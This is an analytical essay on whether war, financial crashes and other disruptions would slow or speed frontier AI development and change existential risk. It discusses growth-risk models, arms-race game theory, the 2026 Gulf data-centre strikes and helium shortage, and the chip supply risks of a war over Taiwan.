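*Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) reviewed studies of people who had lived through wartime violence and found that they tended to take more part in their communities and help others more, though there were signs that they mainly helped their own group. This could make an AI race worse, because a country whose people unite against an enemy may find it easier to mount a national AI project and harder to agree to limits.

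### War as a spur to research

Tomasik's main precedent is the atomic bomb. America's wartime Manhattan Project employed over 130,000 people and cost about $26 billion in 2013 dollars. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China developed their bombs during the Cold War. India's programme followed its conflict with China, Pakistan's followed its defeat by India in 1971, and Israel's grew out of conflict with its neighbours.

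The list includes only countries that started nuclear programmes. Many other countries fought wars without trying to build a bomb, so the list doesn't show how often war leads to a race.

The Manhattan Project is also an odd precedent for a catastrophe, because the country that carried it out hadn't suffered one. American factories were out of reach of enemy bombers, and the economy boomed. Countries closer to the fighting had more trouble. British scientists started early, but Britain joined its work to the American project in 1943. The German invasion of 1941 interrupted Soviet nuclear research, and Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet bomb project, left to protect ships from magnetic mines. The German army gave up control of its project in 1942 because it didn't expect a weapon in time to affect the war. India and Pakistan wanted the bomb but had less money and industry. India didn't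 test one until 1974, and Pakistan didn't until 1998.

War seems to speed up research in countries with spare industrial capacity and deprive it of resources elsewhere. A war over Taiwan could make governments much more eager to develop AI while cutting off the chips they would need. The race between them would then be hostile but slow, at least until someone rebuilt the chip factories.

In 2013, Tomasik was also comparing a race with a peaceful world in which nobody had begun one. Companies now compete to build frontier AI in peacetime, with enormous private investment, so a war would add less urgency than he expected. He also thought a race between governments might be better than one among a dozen private developers, who would find it harder to coordinate. The greater danger now is that a war would end whatever restraint remains. The plans for vetting and standards that accompanied the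 lull of August 2026 would be unlikely to survive a war in which the military wanted the next model.

### Trust between rivals

The harm hostility does depends on why states race. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the contest to build artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, whereas in a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. The table gives made-up values for one government's outcomes in a trust dilemma.

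| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If the government thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will hold back, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. At 80% trust, both sides would hold back. If a crisis reduced trust to 50%, both would race, even though each would still prefer that neither did. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would race at any level of trust, so the crisis would make no difference. Tomasik's argument is therefore strongest if Katzke and Futerman are right about what kind of contest this is.

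A crisis can also increase trust. Tomasik mentions the Robbers Cave study of 1954, in which two hostile groups of campers began to get along once they had problems they could solve only together. He also notes that governments founded the United Nations after the Second World War to prevent another world war. But he thinks wars usually lead to more wars, as the First World War led to the Second.

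The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a better example of a crisis that led to arms control. Within a year, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a direct line between their leaders and joined Britain in signing a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. But the crisis was a near miss that left both governments intact, and neither had to deal with ruined cities or mass hunger. This suggests that a near miss may do more for cooperation than a disaster.

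The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty didn't stop the United States or the Soviet Union from developing new nuclear weapons, since both could go on testing underground. In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, Tomasik quotes the arms control scholar Ted Greenwood, who concluded in 1986 that no agreement had ever stopped the United States from pursuing a technology it wanted and was able to develop. Tomasik cites the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers as counterexamples. Frontier AI has far more uses than a blinding laser, so governments would find it harder to give up.

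### AI progress as a cause of war

AI progress could also cause war. In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Owen Cotton-Barratt considers a period when AI automates research, so that technology, including weapons, changes much faster. He begins with a rough argument from ignorance. If nobody can tell whether this would make nuclear war ten times more likely or ten times less, a current risk of, say, 0.5% a year would become either 5% or 0.05%. The average is about 2.5%, five times the present risk.

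Cotton-Barratt draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who asked why rational states fight when a settlement could spare both sides the losses of war. One reason is that states can't bind themselves to keep a promise. A country about to build a weapon that nobody can resist may offer not to use it, but its rivals couldn't hold it to that offer later, so they may attack while they still can. The threat of nuclear retaliation restrains everyone today, but a country far enough ahead in AI might be able to destroy its rivals' weapons before they could fire them.

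Fearon's other main explanation for war is private information. Each side knows more about its own strength than the other does and has a motive to bluff, so both may expect to win. Rapid, secret progress in AI would make this worse. Leaders would also have to make decisions under great stress about technology they barely understood. A dictator who could rule with machines would have less reason to fear a public that didn't want war.

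Katzke and Futerman use similar reasoning against people who want the United States to win the race. The usual argument for racing is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. If both are true, the losing side has a strong reason to start a war before its rival builds superintelligence.

This depends on one side getting a large lead and the other side seeing it coming. If rivals stay within a few months of each other, nobody gets a weapon the rest can't answer, and the motive to strike first is much weaker. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects specialists' papers on whether AGI would change the nuclear balance at all, or would mainly put destructive tools into more hands. AI could also help keep the peace, for example by carrying out arms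 inspections that both sides trust. Cotton-Barratt expects the danger to grow before such tools are good enough and trusted enough to use.

If Cotton-Barratt is right, continuing AI development carries its own risk of war, which rises as AI improves, so people who want it to continue can't claim that this avoids disruption. He thinks a lasting slowdown of AI would help to prevent war, but a temporary pause could make matters worse if progress was more explosive afterwards or some states kept working in secret. A long investment slump might act like a lasting slowdown, while a two-year chip shortage would be more like a temporary pause.

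Cotton-Barratt also considers whether a nuclear war might be good because it would stop humanity from building dangerous AI. He thinks this is possible but unlikely. Most people would probably survive, along with most technological knowledge, and the surviving powers would be more afraid of each other. They would have stronger reasons to rush for powerful AI and would take less care. Tomasik made the same prediction, and both rely on similar reasoning about fear and rivalry, since nobody has seen how states behave after a large nuclear war.

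## The case that growth and AI progress lower overall risk

If AI development stopped tomorrow, nuclear weapons would still exist and people could still engineer a pandemic. A disruption that delayed advanced AI by ten years would leave people exposed to these dangers for ten more years, probably with less money and weaker technology to deal with them. Some economists conclude that growth is safer. They accept that it produces dangerous technology, but think societies become more willing to pay for protection as they get richer.

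### A model in which risk rises and then falls

Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, turned this idea into an economic model. People in the model produce either consumption, meaning the things they enjoy, or safety, meaning anything that makes a catastrophe less likely, from secure laboratories to arms treaties. The chance of an existential catastrophe in a given year, known as the hazard rate, is

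δₜ = δ̄ × Cₜ^ε × Hₜ^(−β)

- δₜ is the hazard rate in year t.
- δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall level of risk.
- Cₜ is the world's total consumption in that year, and Hₜ is its total output of safety.
- ε measures how strongly consumption raises risk.
- β measures how strongly safety lowers it.

If the world doubles both consumption and safety, the hazard rate changes by a factor of 2^(ε−β). Aschenbrenner's simulation uses 0.4 for ε and 0.3 for β, so doubling both raises the hazard rate by about 7%. A society that always spent the same share of its effort on safety would therefore face increasing risk as it grew.

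But as people become richer, they get less out of extra consumption and have more to lose by dying. In the model, they respond by moving workers, and later scientists, into safety. Risk rises while people are fairly poor, peaks, and then falls towards zero. Aschenbrenner calls this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that some economists see in pollution.

The chance of surviving indefinitely depends on the total risk over all future years. If growth stopped and the hazard rate stayed at 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000. This is why Aschenbrenner thinks stagnation is dangerous even when the risk in any one year seems low.

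In the simulation, the hazard rate today is about 0.1% a year and the chance of long-run survival is 19.3%. Thirty years of faster population growth, which drives economic growth in the model, raises the chance of survival to 20.8%. Risk goes up at first, but people reach the safer stage sooner.

A temporary boom, by contrast, lowers the chance of survival. When Aschenbrenner simulated 40 years of fast growth followed by 40 years of slow growth, so that the economy ended up where it would have been anyway, the chance of survival fell by 0.17 percentage points. So even in this model, a recession would make humanity slightly safer if the economy later caught up to where it would have been, but less safe if the loss were permanent.

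### When growth fails to save us

Growth can't prevent a catastrophe in the 2019 model if

(ε − β) / β > αλ / (1 − φ)

The left side measures how much faster a growing economy raises risk than safety efforts can offset it. The right side measures how much a growing population of researchers can achieve, where α is how much new ideas raise output, λ is how much extra researchers speed up discovery, and φ is how much past discoveries help with new ones. When the left side is larger, risk keeps rising even if almost everyone works on safety. Stopping growth helps only temporarily.

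Published estimates of the right side range from 0.5 to 2. With the simulation's values, the left side is one third, which is below all of these estimates, so survival is possible. But if ε were 0.75 and β slightly below 0.5, the left side would be just over 0.5, and catastrophe would be inevitable if the lowest estimate is correct. Aschenbrenner called this case "surprisingly possible". Survival also requires the value of extra consumption to fall quickly enough as people get richer, because otherwise they never spend enough on safety.

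There is some evidence that richer societies spend more on safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the rising share of spending on health and the sharp rise in research on alternative energy. Neither is mainly meant to prevent extinction, though, and Aschenbrenner couldn't find good data on spending that is.

### The later version

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the model so that it no longer depended on population growth. They began with a simpler argument. If each level of technology carries a certain risk per year, and civilisation has to pass through every level, then moving faster lowers the total risk by shortening the time spent at each one. For example, if a level carries a risk of 0.1% a year, passing through it in five years instead of ten halves the risk at that level.

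They also considered a shock that returned the world to its condition in 1924. Each repeated year might be safer than a year today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the dangerous early stages of biotechnology again. If such shocks kept happening, one of the replays would presumably end in catastrophe.

In their main simulation, today's hazard rate is again about 0.1% a year, but the chance of long-run survival is about 65%. Suddenly advancing technology by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The gap between 65% and the earlier 19.3% comes from assumptions about the distant future that nobody can check, so the direction of these results deserves more attention than their size.

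Trammell and Aschenbrenner warned that the model isn't an argument against regulating risky technology, since strict regulation is one of the ways wealth brings safety. They also warned that the benefit of speed is uncertain when the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from having it, and that the results could reverse if governments manage risk badly.

### The same risks, only sooner

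Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that destroys the civilisation that discovers it. In a comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Aschenbrenner's Effective Altruism Forum post about the 2019 draft, riceissa raised this comparison. Faster growth seems to mean drawing the balls faster without changing how many are black, so humanity would face the same risks sooner.

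The discussion also included a comparison with moving through rain. Background risk is like falling rain, where someone who runs gets less wet because they spend less time in it. Under the urn argument's assumptions, transition risk is like raindrops hanging motionless in the air, and someone passing through would hit the same drops at any speed.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 paper, speed makes no difference to total risk if running two risky experiments at the same time is as dangerous as running them one after the other. If running them at the same time is more dangerous, going faster raises the risk unless safety policy makes up for it. Speed can reduce the risk when one safety measure covers many experiments at once, as when a city tests its sewage for new diseases. Yudkowsky's argument about serial research implies that AI is more dangerous when developed quickly.

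The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* by Trammell and Aschenbrenner still concludes that the safest rate of growth is "typically positive and may easily be high". But 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a concession that permanent stagnation can lower transition risk, because people never carry out the most advanced experiments.

Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) shows that speeding up all progress can be harmful. An extra year of progress helps if humanity will end on a fixed date, say because of an asteroid, since it replaces a year at today's standard of living with one at a higher standard. But if humanity will end because of something it invents, the extra progress also brings the end a year closer, and people lose a year. The essay leaves open which kind of ending is more likely.

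### Time, AI and politics

The 2019 model's curve takes hundreds or thousands of years to rise and fall. riceissa pointed out that faster growth makes extinction more likely over the first hundred years, and that people worried about AI usually have a shorter period in mind. Another commenter replied that different assumptions, such as much faster growth, could compress the curve into decades, but conceded that if AI determines humanity's fate within 50 to 100 years, the long-run benefits of growth would come too late. AI progress since then has strengthened this objection.

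The model also assumes that people will notice AI's risks and pay to reduce them, as with other products of a growing economy. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) argues that this safety spending may never happen if an advanced AI's values become fixed before people realise that growth is making extinction more likely.

Reviewers on the Effective Altruism Forum found that small changes to the hazard formula can overturn the model's conclusions. The model holds ε and β constant, but safety technology might be weak now and become powerful later, perhaps with the help of reliable AI. Someone who measured today's values might therefore wrongly conclude that humanity was doomed. People could also switch to safer products without consuming less. The reviewers accepted the more modest claim that richer people have more reason to pay for their own survival.

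Carl Shulman, who researches existential risk, made a more basic objection in the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. The paper's model assumes that the whole world chooses its safety spending together. Shulman argued that a world that could do that could already have both high consumption and very low risk, and that countries that fear conquest build dangerous technology however rich they are. One reader who agreed with him thought the model was a simple one that "we probably shouldn't use to influence our beliefs very much".

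Shulman's objection matters most for AI, because the model leaves out behaviour like an AI race. But it doesn't show that slower growth is safer, since a poorer world can have races too.

A commenter under *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* asked what happens if risk is low now but will become very high before it falls. Stagnation might then be better than growing through the period of high risk. It would still end in catastrophe eventually, but perhaps only after thousands of years. Someone who cares about how long humanity lasts, rather than whether it lasts indefinitely, could reasonably prefer stagnation.

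### Background risk against transition risk

Delaying AI lowers overall risk only if it reduces transition risk by more than the background risk that builds up during the delay. Suppose background risk is 0.1% a year and successful AI would end it. Over ten years, the chance of a catastrophe from other causes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about one percentage point, so a ten-year delay would have to cut transition risk by at least about that much.

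The exact figure is slightly lower, because a catastrophe during the delay changes the outcome only if humanity would otherwise have survived the transition. If transition risk is 20%, the delay has to reduce it to about 19.2%.

This is a low bar for anyone who thinks AI is very dangerous and that people would use the time well. For someone who puts transition risk at 0.5%, no ten-year delay could be worth it at this rate of background risk. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* similarly concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk when AI risk is high compared with all other risks, and to increase it when AI risk is comparatively low.

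The 0.1% figure is a common benchmark in economics, not a measurement. Someone defending the model in the discussion of the 2019 draft used 1% a century as an example of the current rate. At that rate, a ten-year delay adds only a tenth of a percentage point of risk.

Some of the risk from AI also builds up over time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of keeping a powerful model in use from the danger of building a stronger one. Slowing development prolongs the first danger without reducing the second. A delay helps only if safety research makes enough progress in the meantime, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of research provides.

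Gan's scenario takes its risk estimates from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. In it, rushing from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a company instead puts all its compute into safety for a period before continuing, and finishes no more than a year late, the risk can fall to 8%. By these estimates, that reduction far outweighs a year of background risk. But a company trying to survive a crash is unlikely to put all its compute into safety, as the result requires.

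A delay without safety research could be worse than no delay. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a similar model, in which the danger from existing systems continues throughout a pause and falls only as safety knowledge grows. In the scenario of *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), half of the total hazard comes from time spent with powerful systems. If the same share applied to a 75% risk, a shock that doubled the time spent at each stage without adding safety knowledge would raise the risk to 87.5%.

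### How a disruption changes the sum

A disruption can make a delay more harmful and less beneficial. War or hunger might make nuclear war more likely and leave countries less able to contain a pandemic. Safety researchers might also lose their funding. The table compares some ten-year delays, using invented figures and assuming that transition risk would be 20% without a delay.

| | Background risk per year | Transition risk | Total risk |
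|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | none before the transition | 20% | 20.0% |
| Calm delay, good safety work | 0.1% | 15% | 15.8% |
| Calm delay, no safety gain | 0.1% | 20% | 20.8% |
| Disruption, good safety work | 0.3% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Disruption, no safety gain | 0.3% | 20% | 22.4% |
| Disruption, then a race | 0.3% | 25% | 27.2% |

With background risk at 0.3% a year, the delay has to cut transition risk by about 2.4 percentage points to keep total risk from rising. The shock may also itself be an existential threat. If a nuclear war had a 2% chance of permanently ruining humanity's prospects, that would add about 1.5 percentage points to the total in the row with no safety gain.

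Longer delays have to reduce transition risk much more to lower overall risk. A background risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 9.5% over a century, so a setback of that length would have to cut transition risk from 20% to below 11.6%. Whether it did would depend on whether people handled AI better the second time. Background risk might also fall after the setback. Engineering a pandemic would be harder without advanced laboratories, and if nuclear weapons had been lost, the risk of nuclear war would be lower until somebody rebuilt them.

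A mild recession might barely affect background risk. If so, even a small improvement in AI safety would make delaying AI worthwhile, though a short recession might not delay it by much.

### Would AI remove the other dangers?

These calculations treat all the background risk during a delay as risk added by the delay, which is right only if advanced AI would end that risk. If AI would only halve it, a ten-year delay at 0.1% a year would add half a percentage point. If AI would create as much risk as it removed, the delay would add none.

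*Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* argues that a future without advanced AI isn't very safe, and that a pause makes permanent stagnation more likely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers what would happen if AI compressed a century of progress into a decade. It predicts abundance, but also new and highly destructive technologies. It also warns against leaving every problem for a superintelligent AI to solve, since some will arise before such an AI exists.

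Pandemics matter most here, because an engineered disease is more likely than poverty to cause extinction. In 2025, researchers at MIT used generative AI to design two new antibiotics, one for drug-resistant gonorrhoea and one for the superbug MRSA, and both worked in mice. This shows that AI can help find drugs, but not that it could stop a fast-spreading virus, which would also take clinical trials, factories and governments willing to act. METR's results from 2026 suggest that AI is improving fastest at work a computer can check, and a computer can't check much of the work of pandemic defence. The same knowledge of biology could also help an attacker.

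The International Energy Agency projected in 2025 that widespread use of existing AI applications could cut emissions by the equivalent of about 5% of energy-related emissions in 2035. The cut depends on companies and governments choosing to use AI in this way.

Some direct evidence on healthcare in poorer countries comes from a 2025 study of nearly 40,000 patient visits in Nairobi. OpenAI and the clinic chain Penda Health found that clinicians with an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, but they didn't find a clear improvement in how patients felt afterwards.

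Better clinics and cheaper energy would do a lot for people alive today, and in many of his models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) accepts even a high risk of catastrophe for those people's sake. The effect of these benefits on extinction risk is much less certain. They also come from AI that already exists. A slowdown would let people keep that AI and lose only what better models could add, while a collapse would also take away the clinics and the electricity.

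## How far war slows AI development

All of these views depend on how much a shock would slow AI, and a recent war provides evidence. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Within days, Iranian attacks had damaged three data centres in the Gulf and halted the production of about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories need. Yet by autumn those factories were using more silicon than a year earlier, and AI companies were still releasing stronger models.

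The war spared the parts of the supply chain that would be hardest to replace, so it is a better guide to other regional wars than to a war over Taiwan.

### The strikes on Gulf data centres

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, rents computers to other companies. At the start of March, drones hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. These were probably the first air strikes deliberately aimed at data centres.

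Amazon expected recovery to be "prolonged". *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon's Bahrain region was still effectively offline six months later. In the UAE, Amazon had given up on recovering data held only in one of its three zones, which are groups of data centres with separate power supplies. Most customers had resumed operations by restoring backups or copying their data to other regions.

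Neither Kahn nor Haranas mentions a lost training run. A bank in Dubai needs computers that respond at once and loses business whenever they are down, but a training run can take place anywhere with enough chips and electricity. The leading companies do most of theirs in the United States. Developers also save copies of a model's weights during training, so if they keep a copy elsewhere, a strike would destroy the chips and some recent work but not the model. The only known link to frontier AI is that the American armed forces ran Anthropic's Claude on AWS for some intelligence work, and it isn't publicly known whether the strikes affected that.

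The lost capacity was also small compared with what Amazon was adding. The company had committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, most of it for new infrastructure, and had announced about $18 billion of data centres in Louisiana alone.

The war did more to change plans. The UAE had intended to build a five-gigawatt AI campus, one of the largest outside the United States. In September, Reuters reported that the government was rethinking where and how to build it (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Smaller, hardened sites spread over a wider area would replace the single ten-square-mile site (Stan, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, 2026). This will probably cost more and take longer. But construction continued during the war, and by December two buildings were complete, with a capacity of 200 megawatts,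 or 4% of the original plan (Nagraj, *UAE–US AI Campus*, 2026).

A stronger enemy than Iran could do much more damage. Data centres depend on cooling units and generators that stand in the open, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, pointed out that destroying some of the coolers can shut down a whole site. Iran could reach data centres in the Gulf but not the American ones where most frontier training takes place. A country that could hit those with missiles, or attack the power grid that supplies them, might stop training runs within hours.

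### Why chipmakers need helium

The helium shortage was a more serious test, because it threatened chip factories on the other side of the world. Qatar extracts helium as a by-product of natural gas at Ras Laffan, the world's largest plant for liquefying gas, and ships it through the Strait of Hormuz. The plant stopped production on 2 March, and Iran closed the strait. More strikes in mid-March caused damage that Qatar's state gas company expected to take years to repair, according to Chan (2026), in *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*.

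Chipmakers build circuits on thin silicon discs called wafers. They etch away material to shape the transistors, and the wafer has to stay at a constant temperature during etching. Factories blow helium across the back of the wafer because helium carries heat away very well and doesn't react with other substances. They also use helium to detect leaks. Another unreactive gas such as neon could do the cooling, but a physicist quoted in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) said it might cost 10,000 times as much.

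Helium is also hard to stockpile. Suppliers ship it as an extremely cold liquid, which keeps for 35 to 48 days before it warms up and escapes through the container's valves. About 200 of these containers, worth around $1 million each, were stuck in the Middle East when the war began.

The countries that make the most important chips were badly exposed because they relied on Qatar for rare gases such as helium. South Korea, which leads in memory chips, bought about 65% of its helium from Qatar. Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases there in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*).

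### What people expected, and what happened

Some early warnings were alarming. In March, DW's *Iran war triggers helium shortage, hits semiconductor supply* (2026) said that a long shortage could leave the world short of advanced chips and force companies to scale back their data centre plans. The credit rating agency Fitch thought chipmakers' helium stocks might run out after about six weeks, according to Aris's *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry* (2026). In severe cases, chipmakers would then have to reschedule production or prioritise their most valuable chips.

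The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC said in March that it did not "anticipate any significant impact at this time". Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (23 April 2026) also expected the AI investment boom to survive. It argued that there were other sources of helium, that chipmakers could easily outbid other buyers, and that the biggest chipmakers had reserves and recycling equipment. But it warned that if the war dragged on, a single missing input could stop a production line.

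The shortage lasted far longer than six weeks, and about 30% of world supply was still cut off in early November. According to *China's temporary helium export ban* (Hsiao, 2026), Russia restricted helium exports in April and China temporarily banned them on 10 July, which suggested that China didn't expect the shortage to end soon. The Japanese supplier Nippon Sanso raised its helium prices by more than 30% from July (Chiang, 2026, *Nippon Sanso raises helium prices over 30%*).

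Chip production grew anyway. The best physical measure of it is the area of blank silicon wafers that suppliers ship to chip factories. In the second quarter of 2026, the first full quarter after the cut-off, shipments were 7.4% higher than a year earlier (Evertiq, *Worldwide silicon wafer shipments increase 7.4% in Q2 2026*, 2026). In the third quarter they were 13.4% higher than a year earlier (Evertiq, *Silicon wafer shipments increase 13.4% in Q3 as AI demand broadens*, 2026).

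TSMC's third-quarter revenue rose about 50% from a year earlier to a record $46.7 billion (KSL, *TSMC's third-quarter revenue surges to record, beating market forecast*, 2026). Shipments of its newest generation of chips were also increasing (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*, 2026). Manufacturers were preparing to make more chips, with sales of chipmaking equipment up 45% from a year earlier, according to the trade association SEMI (2026).

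Chip prices did rise, but helium doesn't seem to have been the main reason. Worldwide chip sales reached $517.7 billion in the third quarter, 24.1% more than in the second (Chen, 2026, *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter*). Wafer shipments grew by only 5.1% over the same period, so most of the increase must have come from higher prices or a shift towards more expensive chips. The industry's statistics body attributed its higher sales forecast for the year mainly to AI companies' demand for memory (EconoTimes, 2026, *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion*). Memory was already scarce when the war started.

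### Why the shortage did so little damage

Oxford Economics turned out to be right, for roughly the reasons it gave. By July, the United States had become the leading source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Helium suppliers also give priority to chipmakers and hospitals during a shortage.

Higher helium prices were unlikely to stop chipmakers. Fitch estimates that helium accounts for about 0.5% to 1% of their production costs. Even at 1%, if the price of helium quadrupled, chips would cost only about 3% more to produce.

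Helium recycling probably helped the biggest manufacturers most. DW described it as still in its infancy, while Fitch said that leading factories could recycle 80% to 90% of their helium. A factory that raised its recycling rate from 80% to 90% would have to buy only 10 units of helium for every 100 it used, instead of 20, so it could lose half its purchased supply without making fewer chips.

Smaller companies had a harder time. Polar Semiconductor, an American manufacturer, said one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries. But in November a chemist who spoke to Marketplace hadn't heard of any company shutting a plant.

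These figures don't rule out a small effect. Factories might have made even more chips with plentiful helium, and nobody can observe how many more. The steady flow of new AI models is weaker evidence than the wafer figures, because companies trained most of the models released in 2026 on chips made before the war. It takes months to make and install a chip, and months more to train a model on it. A shortage would have appeared in the wafer figures before it reached the AI companies, but those figures show growth. METR also estimated in October that progress at Anthropic had sped up. If the war slowed frontier AI at all, the effect was too small to detect.

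A war can therefore remove a third of the supply of an essential material for most of a year without stopping AI progress, provided other countries also produce it and chipmakers can outbid other buyers. Advanced chips themselves don't meet the first condition.

### A war over Taiwan

According to Aris, TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips and is the only manufacturer of Nvidia's AI processors. If Taiwan's factories stopped, AI companies couldn't escape the shortage by outbidding phone makers. Only about 10% of the supply would be left, and the largest AI chip designers used about 12% in 2025, so they would have less than before even if they bought every advanced chip made elsewhere. In practice they would have much less, because engineers design each chip for one company's manufacturing process and would need a year or more to adapt it to another's. Taiwan also does most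 of the advanced packaging.

A blockade could stop Taiwan's chip factories without damaging them. The factories need constant electricity, and Taiwan generates much of its power from imported gas. When the Iran war began, Taiwan's government reassured the industry by pointing out that 22 shipments of liquefied gas were due in March and April, or about one every three days. A blockade could turn all of them away. Chemicals and spare parts also arrive by sea or air, and finished chips leave the same way.

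If the blockade ended after a few months, the factories could start up again, and AI companies would have lost those months' chips plus any that were half-finished when the power failed. An invasion could do damage that lasts for years. Fighting might destroy the factories, and the engineers who know how to run them might die or flee. An invader who captured the factories intact would still need parts and technical support from Dutch, American and Japanese companies, whose governments would probably forbid them to help.

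Most published estimates of the damage cover the whole economy. In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics put the cost of a war over Taiwan at about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output, and the cost of a blockade at about half that. Much of the damage in both cases comes from a shortage of chips, which factories everywhere need to make cars, phones and machinery. These estimates don't measure how much AI progress would be lost. AI companies might suffer more than the average business because they rely on the most advanced chips, or less because they already own so many.

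The chips AI companies already own would keep working for years. Meta reported that while it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips for 54 days, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times. At that rate, about 9% of chips would develop a fault each year. Even if every fault destroyed a chip and nobody could replace it, half the chips would still be running after seven years. Technicians can fix many faults, though older chips may fail more often, and data centres also need spare parts that come from Asia. A war over Taiwan would therefore stop the world's stock of AI chips from growing long before it shrank the stock much. AI companies could keep training models and running experiments, but they could no longer count on having several times more compute each year.

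Replacing the factories would take about as long as the chips last, or perhaps longer. Epoch AI estimates that building one cutting-edge factory from scratch takes four to five years in peacetime. TSMC's first factory in Arizona roughly fits that estimate, since construction began in 2021 and mass production in late 2024. When Nvidia showed the first wafer of its Blackwell AI chips from that factory in October 2025, such wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. The American factories would give the industry a start, but nobody could replace all of Taiwan's factories at once, because the Dutch firm ASML builds so few of the machines needed to equip them. Some production would probably recover within two or three years, but most of it would probably take most of a decade.

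China would lose a smaller share of its supply of new AI chips than the United States would, because it makes some at home with older technology. American companies would still have far more chips installed, so the American lead might survive a short war, but a long one could let China catch up. If the two countries fought each other, the fighting might also spread to their power grids and data centres, which would stop even the existing chips from running.

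### How war could speed AI up

War also gives governments reasons to want more AI. According to Kahn, several news organisations reported that the American military used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles during the strikes on Iran. Once commanders depend on a model, they have a reason to pay for better models and to make sure the developer gets chips and electricity. That dependence also makes the developer's data centres more attractive targets. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military.

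Governments also put money into the supply chain. In October the United States classified helium as a critical material, which makes more federal financing available to producers (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). The measure will better protect American chip production from the next war in the Gulf. The UAE's decision to protect its AI campus instead of cancelling it is another sign that a government under attack may become more determined to acquire AI.

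In wartime, governments can also set aside rules that slow construction or require companies to treat customers equally. The American Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president require companies to fill government orders first. A president could use it to send scarce chips to a few AI projects, or waive environmental reviews for the power plants that supply them. But wars also lead to new restrictions. Russia and China both responded to the helium shortage by limiting exports of the gas.

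In 2026 the war probably sped up AI development only a little compared with commercial investment. Companies were already spending as fast as they could get chips, memory and electricity, and military buyers couldn't get better models sooner by competing for the same supplies. Military demand would matter more if private investors cut their funding, because governments could then keep funding AI development that would otherwise stop.

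A war over Taiwan could, for a while, slow the field as a whole and still bring forward the most powerful model. After the loss of Taiwan, extra money would mostly raise the price of the remaining chips, but a government could still give one project far more compute by taking it from others. Suppose five companies have equal numbers of chips, and the government combines all the chips for a single military project. That project would have five times as much compute as any of the companies had before, which is about how much the largest training runs had been growing each year. It would need no new chips, as long as it could connect the data centres well enough to use them together.

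## How far recession and a market crash slow AI development

A financial crash would slow AI development by cutting off the money for new chip factories and data centres, though the existing ones would remain. How much it slowed development would depend on who supplies that money and how quickly they could stop.

### Who pays for frontier AI

Four American companies, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, pay for much of AI development with what they earn from cloud computing, advertising, software and online shopping. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculated that their capital spending on buildings and equipment came to over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. Amazon's share includes warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, but most of the total goes on data centres and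 the chips inside them.

This takes nearly all the cash these businesses produce. In the year to September they had $62 billion left after running costs and capital spending, down from $209 billion the year before. In the third quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they brought in. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, about $270 billion more than in 2026. Unless their profits rise steeply, they will have to borrow most of the increase.

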